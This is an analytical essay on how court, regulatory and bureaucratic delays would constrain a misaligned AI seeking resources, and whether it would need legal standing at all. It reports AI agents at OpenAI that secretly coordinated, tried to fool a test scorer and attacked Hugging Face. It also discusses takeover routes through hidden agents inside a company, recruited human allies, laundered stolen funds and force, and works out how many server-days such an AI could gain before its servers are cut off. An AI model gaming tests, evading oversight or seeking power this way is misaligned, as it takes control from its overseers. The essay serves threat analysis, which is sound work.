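People who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer filed about 23,000 cases a year from 2005 to 2022. They filed 41,490 in 2025 and another 29,323 by May 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). ("Pro se" means without a lawyer.)

AI is probably a large part of the reason. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that such cases held steady at 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, before rising to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Among 1,600 complaints run through an AI-text detector, the share flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Cases increased most where a lawsuit mostly requires a clear account of what happened, such as in consumer credit disputes, and hardly at all in patent or securities law. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused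 the rise, because everyone got access to it at once, which left no comparison group.

These cases also create more work. By mid-2025, each court's records from the first 180 days of such cases contained 158% more documents and other entries than the earlier average.

The increase in lawsuits hasn't led to more victories. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The AI-style complaints cited more law, but 61.1% of them were dismissed, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win. The data end in 2025, and most of the plaintiffs were probably amateurs using ordinary chatbots. A current AI system that had studied a case for the equivalent of years would write a much better complaint.

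There is little sign so far that the rise in filings has delayed trials. Total federal filings rose 18.8% in the year to June 2026, while the median wait for a civil trial fell from 34.1 months to 33.7. Delays may come later, since most cases that reached trial that year began before the biggest increases. AI is also not the only cause of the growth. The federal government was the defendant in 36.9% of new civil cases in March 2026, according to TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026*, and immigration detainees filed many of those cases.

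The English county court received a record 571,250 claims in April to June 2026, but its median wait for larger claims fell by six weeks. The government thinks private parking claims drove much of the increase. Most defendants never respond, and only about 12,000 claims went to trial in those three months, according to the Law Gazette.

A company that wanted to cause delay could contest everything. US federal courts can cope with their caseload partly because almost nobody insists on a trial. If another 1% of the 355,243 cases had gone to trial, there would have been about 5,000 trials instead of 1,462.

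The AI would face some limits that the amateurs don't. A company can't represent itself in a US federal court and must hire a lawyer, who signs each filing and can face penalties if it is baseless. Judges also limit the length of legal arguments, and can require someone who keeps filing worthless cases to get permission before filing another. At $405 each, a thousand federal lawsuits would cost $405,000 in filing fees, but finding lawyers willing to sign them all would be harder than paying the fees.

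### Who gains from delay

If the AI's company has the servers and no judge has restricted it, it can keep computing throughout a 34-month wait for trial. But if a bank has already frozen the company's account, it can't pay its bills during that wait. A similar delay hurt Custodia, which spent six years seeking a Federal Reserve account while the Fed only had to keep refusing.

Both sides would therefore fight hardest over the preliminary injunction. An AI could answer the other side's evidence overnight, which would help it more at this stage than at a trial years later. But if the AI lost, an appeal would not normally suspend the injunction, so the company would have to obey the order during the appeal.

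A company can also gain time by filing for bankruptcy, which in the United States automatically pauses most private lawsuits against it. The pause generally doesn't apply to criminal cases or to government agencies acting to protect the public, and a court supervises the company's spending.

### A company with servers in three countries

Suppose a Delaware company rents 1,000 servers from each of three cloud providers, one in the United States, one in England and one in India. The company has broken into a bank's computers, and investigators think a misaligned AI is directing it. The times below are estimates, counted from the day investigators identify all three contracts. The likely times include gathering evidence and hiring local lawyers.

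| Step | Earliest | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Providers suspend the accounts under their own terms | Within hours | 1–7 days |
| US restraining order | 1 day | 1–3 weeks |
| US warrant to seize the company's money | 1 day | 2–6 weeks |
| English injunction and freezing order | 1 day | 1–3 weeks |
| Indian temporary injunction | 2–3 days | 3–10 weeks |
| US preliminary injunction | 2 weeks | 1–2 months |
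| US judgment after a trial | 3 months | 2–3 years or more |

India's figure is much lower than the 1,445 days an ordinary dispute takes there, because its judges can also grant urgent orders without hearing the other side. These times assume that the bank sues there directly. If American prosecutors had to ask the Indian government for help, the request could take most of a year. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests from foreign governments to the United States took about ten months.

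If the servers go offline on day 10 in the United States, day 14 in England and day 46 in India, the company gets 70,000 server-days of computing after it is discovered. About two thirds of that comes from India. Getting the American order on day 1 would cut the total by 9,000 server-days, while halving the Indian wait would cut it by 23,000.

Acting in one country first would also warn the AI, which might move its money or copy itself elsewhere. The bank could ask the courts to keep the orders secret and have all three carried out on day 46. The company would then get 138,000 server-days, nearly twice as many, but it would have no warning. Which plan is better depends on how much damage the AI could do with the extra computing and how easily it could move.

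If a single American cloud company ran all three sites, one US court order might be enough, because a US court can tell a company under its authority what to do with its servers abroad. The number of providers may therefore matter more than the number of countries.

The fastest option is for all three providers to suspend the accounts without a court order. If they did so on the first day, the company would get at most 3,000 server-days. A cautious provider might want an order first, though, in case the customer sued. If the AI had copied itself to a fourth provider that nobody knew about, investigators would have to find that contract before any of these steps could begin there.

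## Whether automating government and legal services will remove the delays

Most of the delays given so far come from offices where people do nearly all the work. Many of these offices now want AI to do more of it, so anyone estimating delays for 2028 or 2030 has to guess how much faster these offices will get.

AI can reduce handling time and, as a result, queue time. Only lawmakers and other rule-makers can shorten a mandatory waiting period or drop a track-record requirement.

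Some laws also limit which decisions software may make. Since 2017, Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions, but only where a specific law permits them and officials have no discretion. A simple registration might qualify, but a banking licence that depends on regulators' judgement of the bank's managers would not.

### What AI has changed so far

| Where AI helps | Before | After | Evidence | Who decides |
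|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review, priority drugs | 8.0 months | 8.0 months | Official yearly figures | FDA officials |
| FDA review, other drugs | 11.9 months | 12.0 months | Official yearly figures | FDA officials |
| Summaries of UK asylum interviews | Not published | 23 minutes less per case | Official pilot | A caseworker |
| Digitising old UK planning records | 1–2 hours each | 3 minutes each | Government announcement of council trials | Council planners |
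| Small construction disputes | 60–75 days | 30–45 days | The arbitration provider's projection | A human arbitrator |
| New laws in the United Arab Emirates | Not published | Up to 70% faster | Government target | The country's rulers |

The FDA figures are medians from the agency's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. They are a weak test of Elsa, the AI assistant the agency gave its staff in June 2025, because the fiscal year ended only four months later. The average staff time for each of the most novel applications rose slightly, from 7,718 to 7,849 hours. But both numbers are three-year averages, so a few months of savings would barely change them.

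According to R&D World, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said a reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. Three working days are about 24 hours, or 0.3% of the 7,849 hours of work on an application. Elsa, the agency's AI tool, would have to save that much time about 160 times on a single application to halve the work.

Even that might not lead to earlier decisions. The FDA aims to decide most novel priority applications within 6 months, and standard ones within 10, after a 60-day filing period. The totals of 8 and 12 months are almost exactly the same as the medians. An agency that plans its work around a deadline may spend the time it saves on other cases. To get faster decisions, the FDA would probably also have to set earlier deadlines, as it did for drugs with priority vouchers.

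AI may have helped the FDA avoid getting slower. Its drug and biologics centres had a net loss of nearly 1,000 staff in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, yet reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the novel drugs approved that year, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. But an RBC Capital Markets analysis cited in the same article covered a wider group of approvals and found that 78% were on time in the second half of 2025, down from the usual 85–90%.

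Applications filed also rose by about 22%, from 129 to 157. If each would otherwise have needed as much work as before, AI would have had to cut the hours per application by 18% to keep the total workload level. The agency still had over 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If a government responds to automation by employing fewer people, the delays may stay the same.

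FDA experts remain responsible for checking what Elsa produces (Straight Arrow News, *FDA develops its own AI for clinical reviews, investigations and more*). They have reason to check, because when Elsa was new, some staff told Al-Faruque (2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*) that it gave wrong answers. In May 2026, the agency also announced a trial of one-day inspections for low-risk sites, including factories, which it selects with the help of AI-backed risk analysis (Sidley, *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*).

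A British Home Office pilot tested AI in casework more directly. One tool summarised asylum interviews and saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case. Another searched country information and saved 37 minutes, so using both saved an hour. The evaluators removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Saving an hour is useful, but it is small compared with the months that asylum applicants commonly wait.

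The planning tool, Extract, turns old paper maps and documents into digital data. Councils mostly do this work in the background, so saving two hours on a record doesn't take two hours off a planning application or shorten the weeks in which neighbours can object.

Officials can also save time with AI without the public getting faster service. In a trial of Microsoft's AI assistant across the British government, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same product and found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

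### Drafting is a small part of making a law

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest changes to the law and issue legislation up to 70% faster. *AI-Generated Law* (2025), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls this emphasis on speed misguided. Drafting rarely holds up a new law. People have to amend it, bargain over it and agree on it, and the essay argues that this takes time even among a small ruling elite.

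Faster drafting alone could save 70% of the time only if drafting took up at least that much of it. The 70% saving is more plausible if the rulers also plan to spend less time consulting and debating, which they could do without AI.

American agencies face more fixed steps. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials hoped to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and one suggested that Gemini could produce the text in 20 minutes. For a major rule, the White House then normally has up to 90 days to review the proposal, and the public often gets 60 days to comment. The White House has up to another 90 days to review the final version, and the rule generally takes effect 60 days after publication. At full length, these steps would take 300 days, not counting the time the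 agency needs to answer the comments. An agency can skip some of them if it has good cause, but opponents of the rule can challenge that decision in court.

AI could shorten waits much more by helping governments find rules to abolish. Ohio began using it in 2020 to revise its administrative code, and the lieutenant governor at the time credited the project with removing 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. Nobody has shown how much waiting this saved, but Iowa sped up its air permits by removing steps. AI can search a whole legal code for similar steps in an afternoon, though legislators would still have to agree to remove them.

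### An arbitrator that had decided nothing

Companies can agree to settle disputes through arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The AI summarises the case, the parties correct the summary, and the AI then drafts a decision. According to AAA-ICDR (2025), a human arbitrator revises the draft if necessary and issues the award.

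The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has said its AI arbitrator could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 (Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026)), a saving of 40–50%. But AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises a saving of only 20–25%, which would bring the same cases down to roughly 45–60 days. Neither figure is a measured result. By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had issued no awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it (Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026)).

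A fast decision can also lead to a second dispute about whether it is valid. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI. In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill that would stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

If the AAA's time estimates prove right, an AI's company could settle a small contract dispute in a month or two instead of waiting almost three years for a federal trial. Ordinary documents-only arbitration already saves most of that time. Neither kind of arbitration would help the company get a licence or resist a government order, because the government hasn't agreed to arbitrate.

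### Why the waits could still shrink a lot

These results are mostly from 2024 and 2025, when the tools were much weaker than today's. A small reduction in handling time can also cut the wait by a much larger percentage. Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a day, receives 90 and spends 15 hours on each. Saving one hour per case would raise its capacity to about 107 cases a day and, by the simple queue formula used earlier, cut the average wait by about 41%.

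AI can also help applicants get their forms right the first time. A system that checked each form before filing could help many other offices improve as the US patent office did with trademarks.

States that compete for company registrations, as Delaware does, have a financial reason to automate. A regulator that must prevent bank failures or unsafe medicines has less to gain from being the fastest.

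*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that governments should act now to remove obstacles to their own use of advanced AI. It points out that civil servants working on sensitive subjects in the United States and Britain can't easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could relax their purchasing and data rules, agree on confidentiality with AI companies and train staff before they urgently need AI's help. The paper is mainly concerned that officials may have to make many important decisions in a short time, not that businesses wait too long for permits. It also warns that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, even with help from superintelligent AI.

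I̶n̶ practice, a

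## Whether a misaligned AI would need legal standing at all

The delays described so far matter only if an AI has to go through legal processes, and Amodei made that assumption only about an aligned AI. A misaligned AI could get computing power, money or equipment in other ways, each of which avoids some delays but creates new problems.

| Route | Waits it avoids | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside an organisation that already has legal standing | Registration, bank checks and building a track record | The organisation can withdraw access at any moment |
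| Act through human allies | None, unless an ally already has a company or money | Time to recruit allies, who may talk, quit or keep the property |
| Take resources unlawfully | Nearly every wait for permission | Frozen accounts, laundering and pursuit by the police |
| Use force | Every wait for permission | Time to build up strength, and retaliation |

An AI could also combine these routes, for example by stealing money and giving it to an ally to spend.

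### Using a company's own computers

Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the computers an AI already runs on may be the most valuable resource it could get. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that a company that had just trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 1,000 times Google's workforce. Copies that secretly used the company's servers for their own purposes would not need a lease, a bank account or a supplier's trust.

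The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Karnofsky also assumes, without arguing for it in that post, that the AI systems would cooperate with each other against humans.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some evidence on that assumption. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and meant to keep them apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated anyway, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

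Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents were working together. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 July until 13 July, when it cut off their access. OpenAI was already supplying the computers, so the agents didn't have to rent any.

OpenAI took longer to find out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had legal control over the agents, but for a week after the attack ended it did not know what they had done.

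But the agents gained little that lasted. Many of their runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and activity then fell. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. They were also trying to pass a test, not to acquire property. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast AI agents can gain practical control, but weak evidence of how long they could keep it. METR investigated only the period up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems after that.

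Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She describes a takeover that starts inside an AI company. A hidden group of agents brings in newer models, gradually gains control of the company's AI development, and can seize military power once governments and armed forces depend on its systems. In August she thought that leading AI agents would probably be able to establish such a group within six months. This forecast covers only the first step of the takeover she describes.

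The first step resembles what happened in July, but there is no similar evidence for the later steps. On this route, legal delays would slow the AI only as much as they slowed the company. If the company needed a permit for a new data centre, the hidden agents would have to wait for it too.

### Property in a human ally's name

Karnofsky also argues that AI systems could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or sincerely promising to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. The AIs could give these people inventions or plans for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy a site. The site "would officially be human property", so the authorities might struggle to detect the danger and respond.

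Working through an ally gets around the AI's inability to own anything. The ally has legal control, and the AI has practical control for as long as the ally does what it asks. The ally still has to apply for everything like anyone else, so the delays remain. In the earlier example, a new company with a cooperative owner needed 22 business days to get a working bank account. A first substantial contract might take another one to three months. The AI would save that time only if it recruited someone who already had a suitable company, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

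The AI would also have no legal protection against its ally. If the ally died, the ally's heirs would inherit the servers. If the ally sold the servers and kept the money, the AI could not sue. Spreading the property among 20 people would limit the damage any one of them could do but make exposure more likely. If each had an independent 5% chance of going to the police within a year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 64%.

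### Grace's case for a slow rise

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that intelligence alone would bring an AI much power. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American is far more powerful because of what other people have discovered and built. How much of this any one person can use depends on their role and rights, such as whether they have a job, pay or citizenship.

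AI systems can probably learn most of what humans know by reading, but people can refuse them roles and rights. An AI that does brilliant work for its owner normally receives no wages, so the owner keeps the profits. Grace concludes that AI systems with roughly human abilities would not amass power as easily as people imagine.

Her argument is convincing about legal control but weaker about practical control, because people often give AI systems roles without giving them rights. Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, hires employees even though it can't sign an employment contract for itself. OpenAI's agents had no rights either, but they had powerful computers and hundreds of collaborators.

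Grace acknowledges that an AI writing advertisements might sneak in a little material that furthers its own goals, and that AI systems might still take power in the long run. She also presents her essay as a list of possible gaps in the argument for AI risk, some of which other people may have filled.

Whether Karnofsky or Grace is closer to the truth depends largely on how closely owners watch their AI systems. If owners quickly notice that an AI is using their servers for its own ends, they can take the servers back, and the AI has to start again. But if they don't notice for a year, the AI's lack of rights makes little difference during that year.

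### How soon thieves can spend stolen money

Government hackers are useful for judging the unlawful route because they are skilled, well funded and safe from arrest at home. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.36 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes.

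TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, puts North Korea's thefts at $7.4 billion in 2026 up to 30 October. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports a total of about $2 billion for all of 2025, or 59% of all crypto stolen that year. The rise comes entirely from the Binance theft, without which the 2026 figure would be about $1 billion.

The thieves could not freely use most of what they took:

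| What happened to the Binance money | Amount | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen by 30 October | Nearly $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Still in the thieves' hands on 30 October | $2.4 billion | 38% |
| The rest, probably passed to launderers | About $1.3 billion | 20% |
| Returned to Binance by 2 December | $28 million | 0.4% |

The other rows already include the money in the last row. The table also shows how long lawful owners can take to recover their money. Companies that issue cryptocurrencies froze much of the money within weeks, and by 12 November the US government had a court's permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it. A judge then typically has to decide who has a legitimate claim, as The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called the $28 million the first major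 recovery.

In *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, a researcher told Greig (2026) that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The group therefore gives up part of the money to get the rest sooner. Most of Binance's money disappeared in 20 minutes, but North Korean hackers typically took about 45 days to launder the proceeds of a large theft, according to a 2025 finding by the crypto-tracing company Chainalysis.

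Thieves without state backing can take much longer. The thief who stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 had moved only about a fifth of them when US authorities seized the rest more than five years later.

After laundering stolen money, an AI would still have to buy equipment and wait for delivery. Good figures for the time between a theft and the delivery of equipment don't seem to exist, so 45 days is best treated as a minimum for very large purchases. An AI that stole a small amount might be able to spend it much sooner. Unlike North Korea's hackers, an AI would probably depend on computers in a country whose police wanted to stop it.

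### What unlawful owners can't do

Having stolen money or servers is much less useful than owning them.

- Borrow. A lender usually wants a legal claim on the equipment it pays for, and a thief can't give one. If a lender covers 70% of the price, a lawful company with $30 million can buy $100 million of equipment. A thief with $30 million can buy only $30 million.
- Insure. An insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied about where the property came from. A fire in a thief's data centre could therefore destroy everything the thief had.
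- Sue. Courts don't help criminals enforce their bargains. In 1725 an English highwayman sued his partner for a share of their takings, and the court threw out the case and fined the solicitors. An AI whose launderer kept all the money would have no better luck.
- Buy large equipment openly. Few companies make large power transformers, and buyers often wait two years or more for one. The manufacturer has to know where to deliver it, and the police have the whole wait to trace the payments.

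These limits apply only once someone knows or suspects that the property is stolen. Until then, a company that looks legitimate can do all four, as the corporate frauds did. An AI that needed only a month of computing time might not have to do any of them.

### Taking control by force

Force can bring practical control quickly, but others may refuse to recognise it. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and occupied it within about two days. The United States froze Kuwait's American assets the same day to keep them from Iraq, and four days later the UN Security Council banned trade with both Iraq and occupied Kuwait. Iraq had Kuwait's oil fields but could hardly sell the oil. Kuwait's exiled government could still use its investments abroad, and a military coalition drove Iraq out after about seven months.

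An AI could avoid this outcome if it no longer needed trade and nobody was strong enough to remove it. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might already be operating military drones, or might make a deal with a government for protection. Their base could then become dangerous enough that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

Unless it could take over existing weapons, an AI that planned to use force eventually would first need factories, chips and power equipment, and it would have to get them while humans could still stop it. Buying them lawfully through a company would attract less resistance than seizing them, so the AI might still spend months or years waiting for permits and deliveries.

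### When people hand over control themselves

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI breaking the law or even trying to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in them. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

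A government that lives on taxes from its workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to pay. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it could ignore its citizens, as the rulers of some oil-rich countries do. Citizens might then find it harder to vote for rules that protect them from those companies.

The same thing could happen inside a company. Suppose a firm lets AI handle its purchasing this year, its hiring next year and its finances the year after. The directors keep legal control and could vote to switch the AI off in an afternoon. But if nobody at the firm still knows how to do that work, switching off the AI might mean closing for months while competitors took its customers. The AI would then have practical control of the firm, even though the directors had approved every step.

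Legal delays offer little protection here, because nobody is trying to stop the process. A registry or regulator handles the applications as ordinary business. The process can move only as fast as organisations adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, while others expect it to go much faster. People would also have more time to notice the problem than in a sudden takeover, though they might find it hard to agree on when to stop.

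### Would rights make peace more attractive?

Some researchers think that giving AI systems more legal standing would make humans safer. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three people behind the A-corp proposal, made this argument in an earlier article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They compare humans and misaligned AIs to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Here is a version with invented scores:

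| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 3, AI 3 | Humans 0, AI 5 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5, AI 0 | Humans 1, AI 1 |

If humans keep the peace, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same choice, since they could shut the AI down before it acted. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1 each.

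Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Humans and AIs could then profit from years of trade. If trade raised each side's score for peace from 3 to 6, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, because it would score 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. The rights would therefore help only if both sides expected the rights to last.

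Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a similar argument using an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If the AI had roughly human abilities and stole paperclips, it would risk being deactivated and getting no more. If it could legally earn money and buy them, trade would be safer. Barnett accepts that legal rights would not stop an AI that wanted to harm people as an end in itself, but he thinks such AIs would be rare.

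The main objection is that an AI able to win would still prefer to take everything. Suppose lawful trade would eventually give an AI 10% of the world's wealth, while a successful takeover would give it everything and a failed one nothing. If the AI values wealth in proportion to the amount, it should prefer trade only while its chance of winning is below 10%. If it could expect only 0.1% without rights, it should prefer a takeover at any chance above 0.1%. Rights would therefore make peace attractive to many more AIs, but not to one that was confident of winning. The wealth an AI earned through trade might also improve its chances of a successful takeover.

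Arbel and colleagues answer that the law could still confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that other AI-run companies that profit from trade would have reason to help stop a rebel. But those companies would help only if they wanted to protect the existing order. If they were strong enough, they might all gain more by joining the rebel and dividing up what humans own. Most people also obey the law partly because they think they should, and a society of AIs without that motive might need much stricter enforcement.

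Arbel and colleagues also consider whether A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AIs accumulate wealth. They reply that the profits from AI would otherwise probably go to the few companies that own it, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments might stop wanting to redistribute it.

A property right that took a year to use would give an AI little reason to keep the peace if it expected its developer to replace it within six months. Delaware's draft bill would not give it such a right at all. Faster registries and courts would make lawful trade more attractive to an AI with little time, but they would also let it gather resources sooner.
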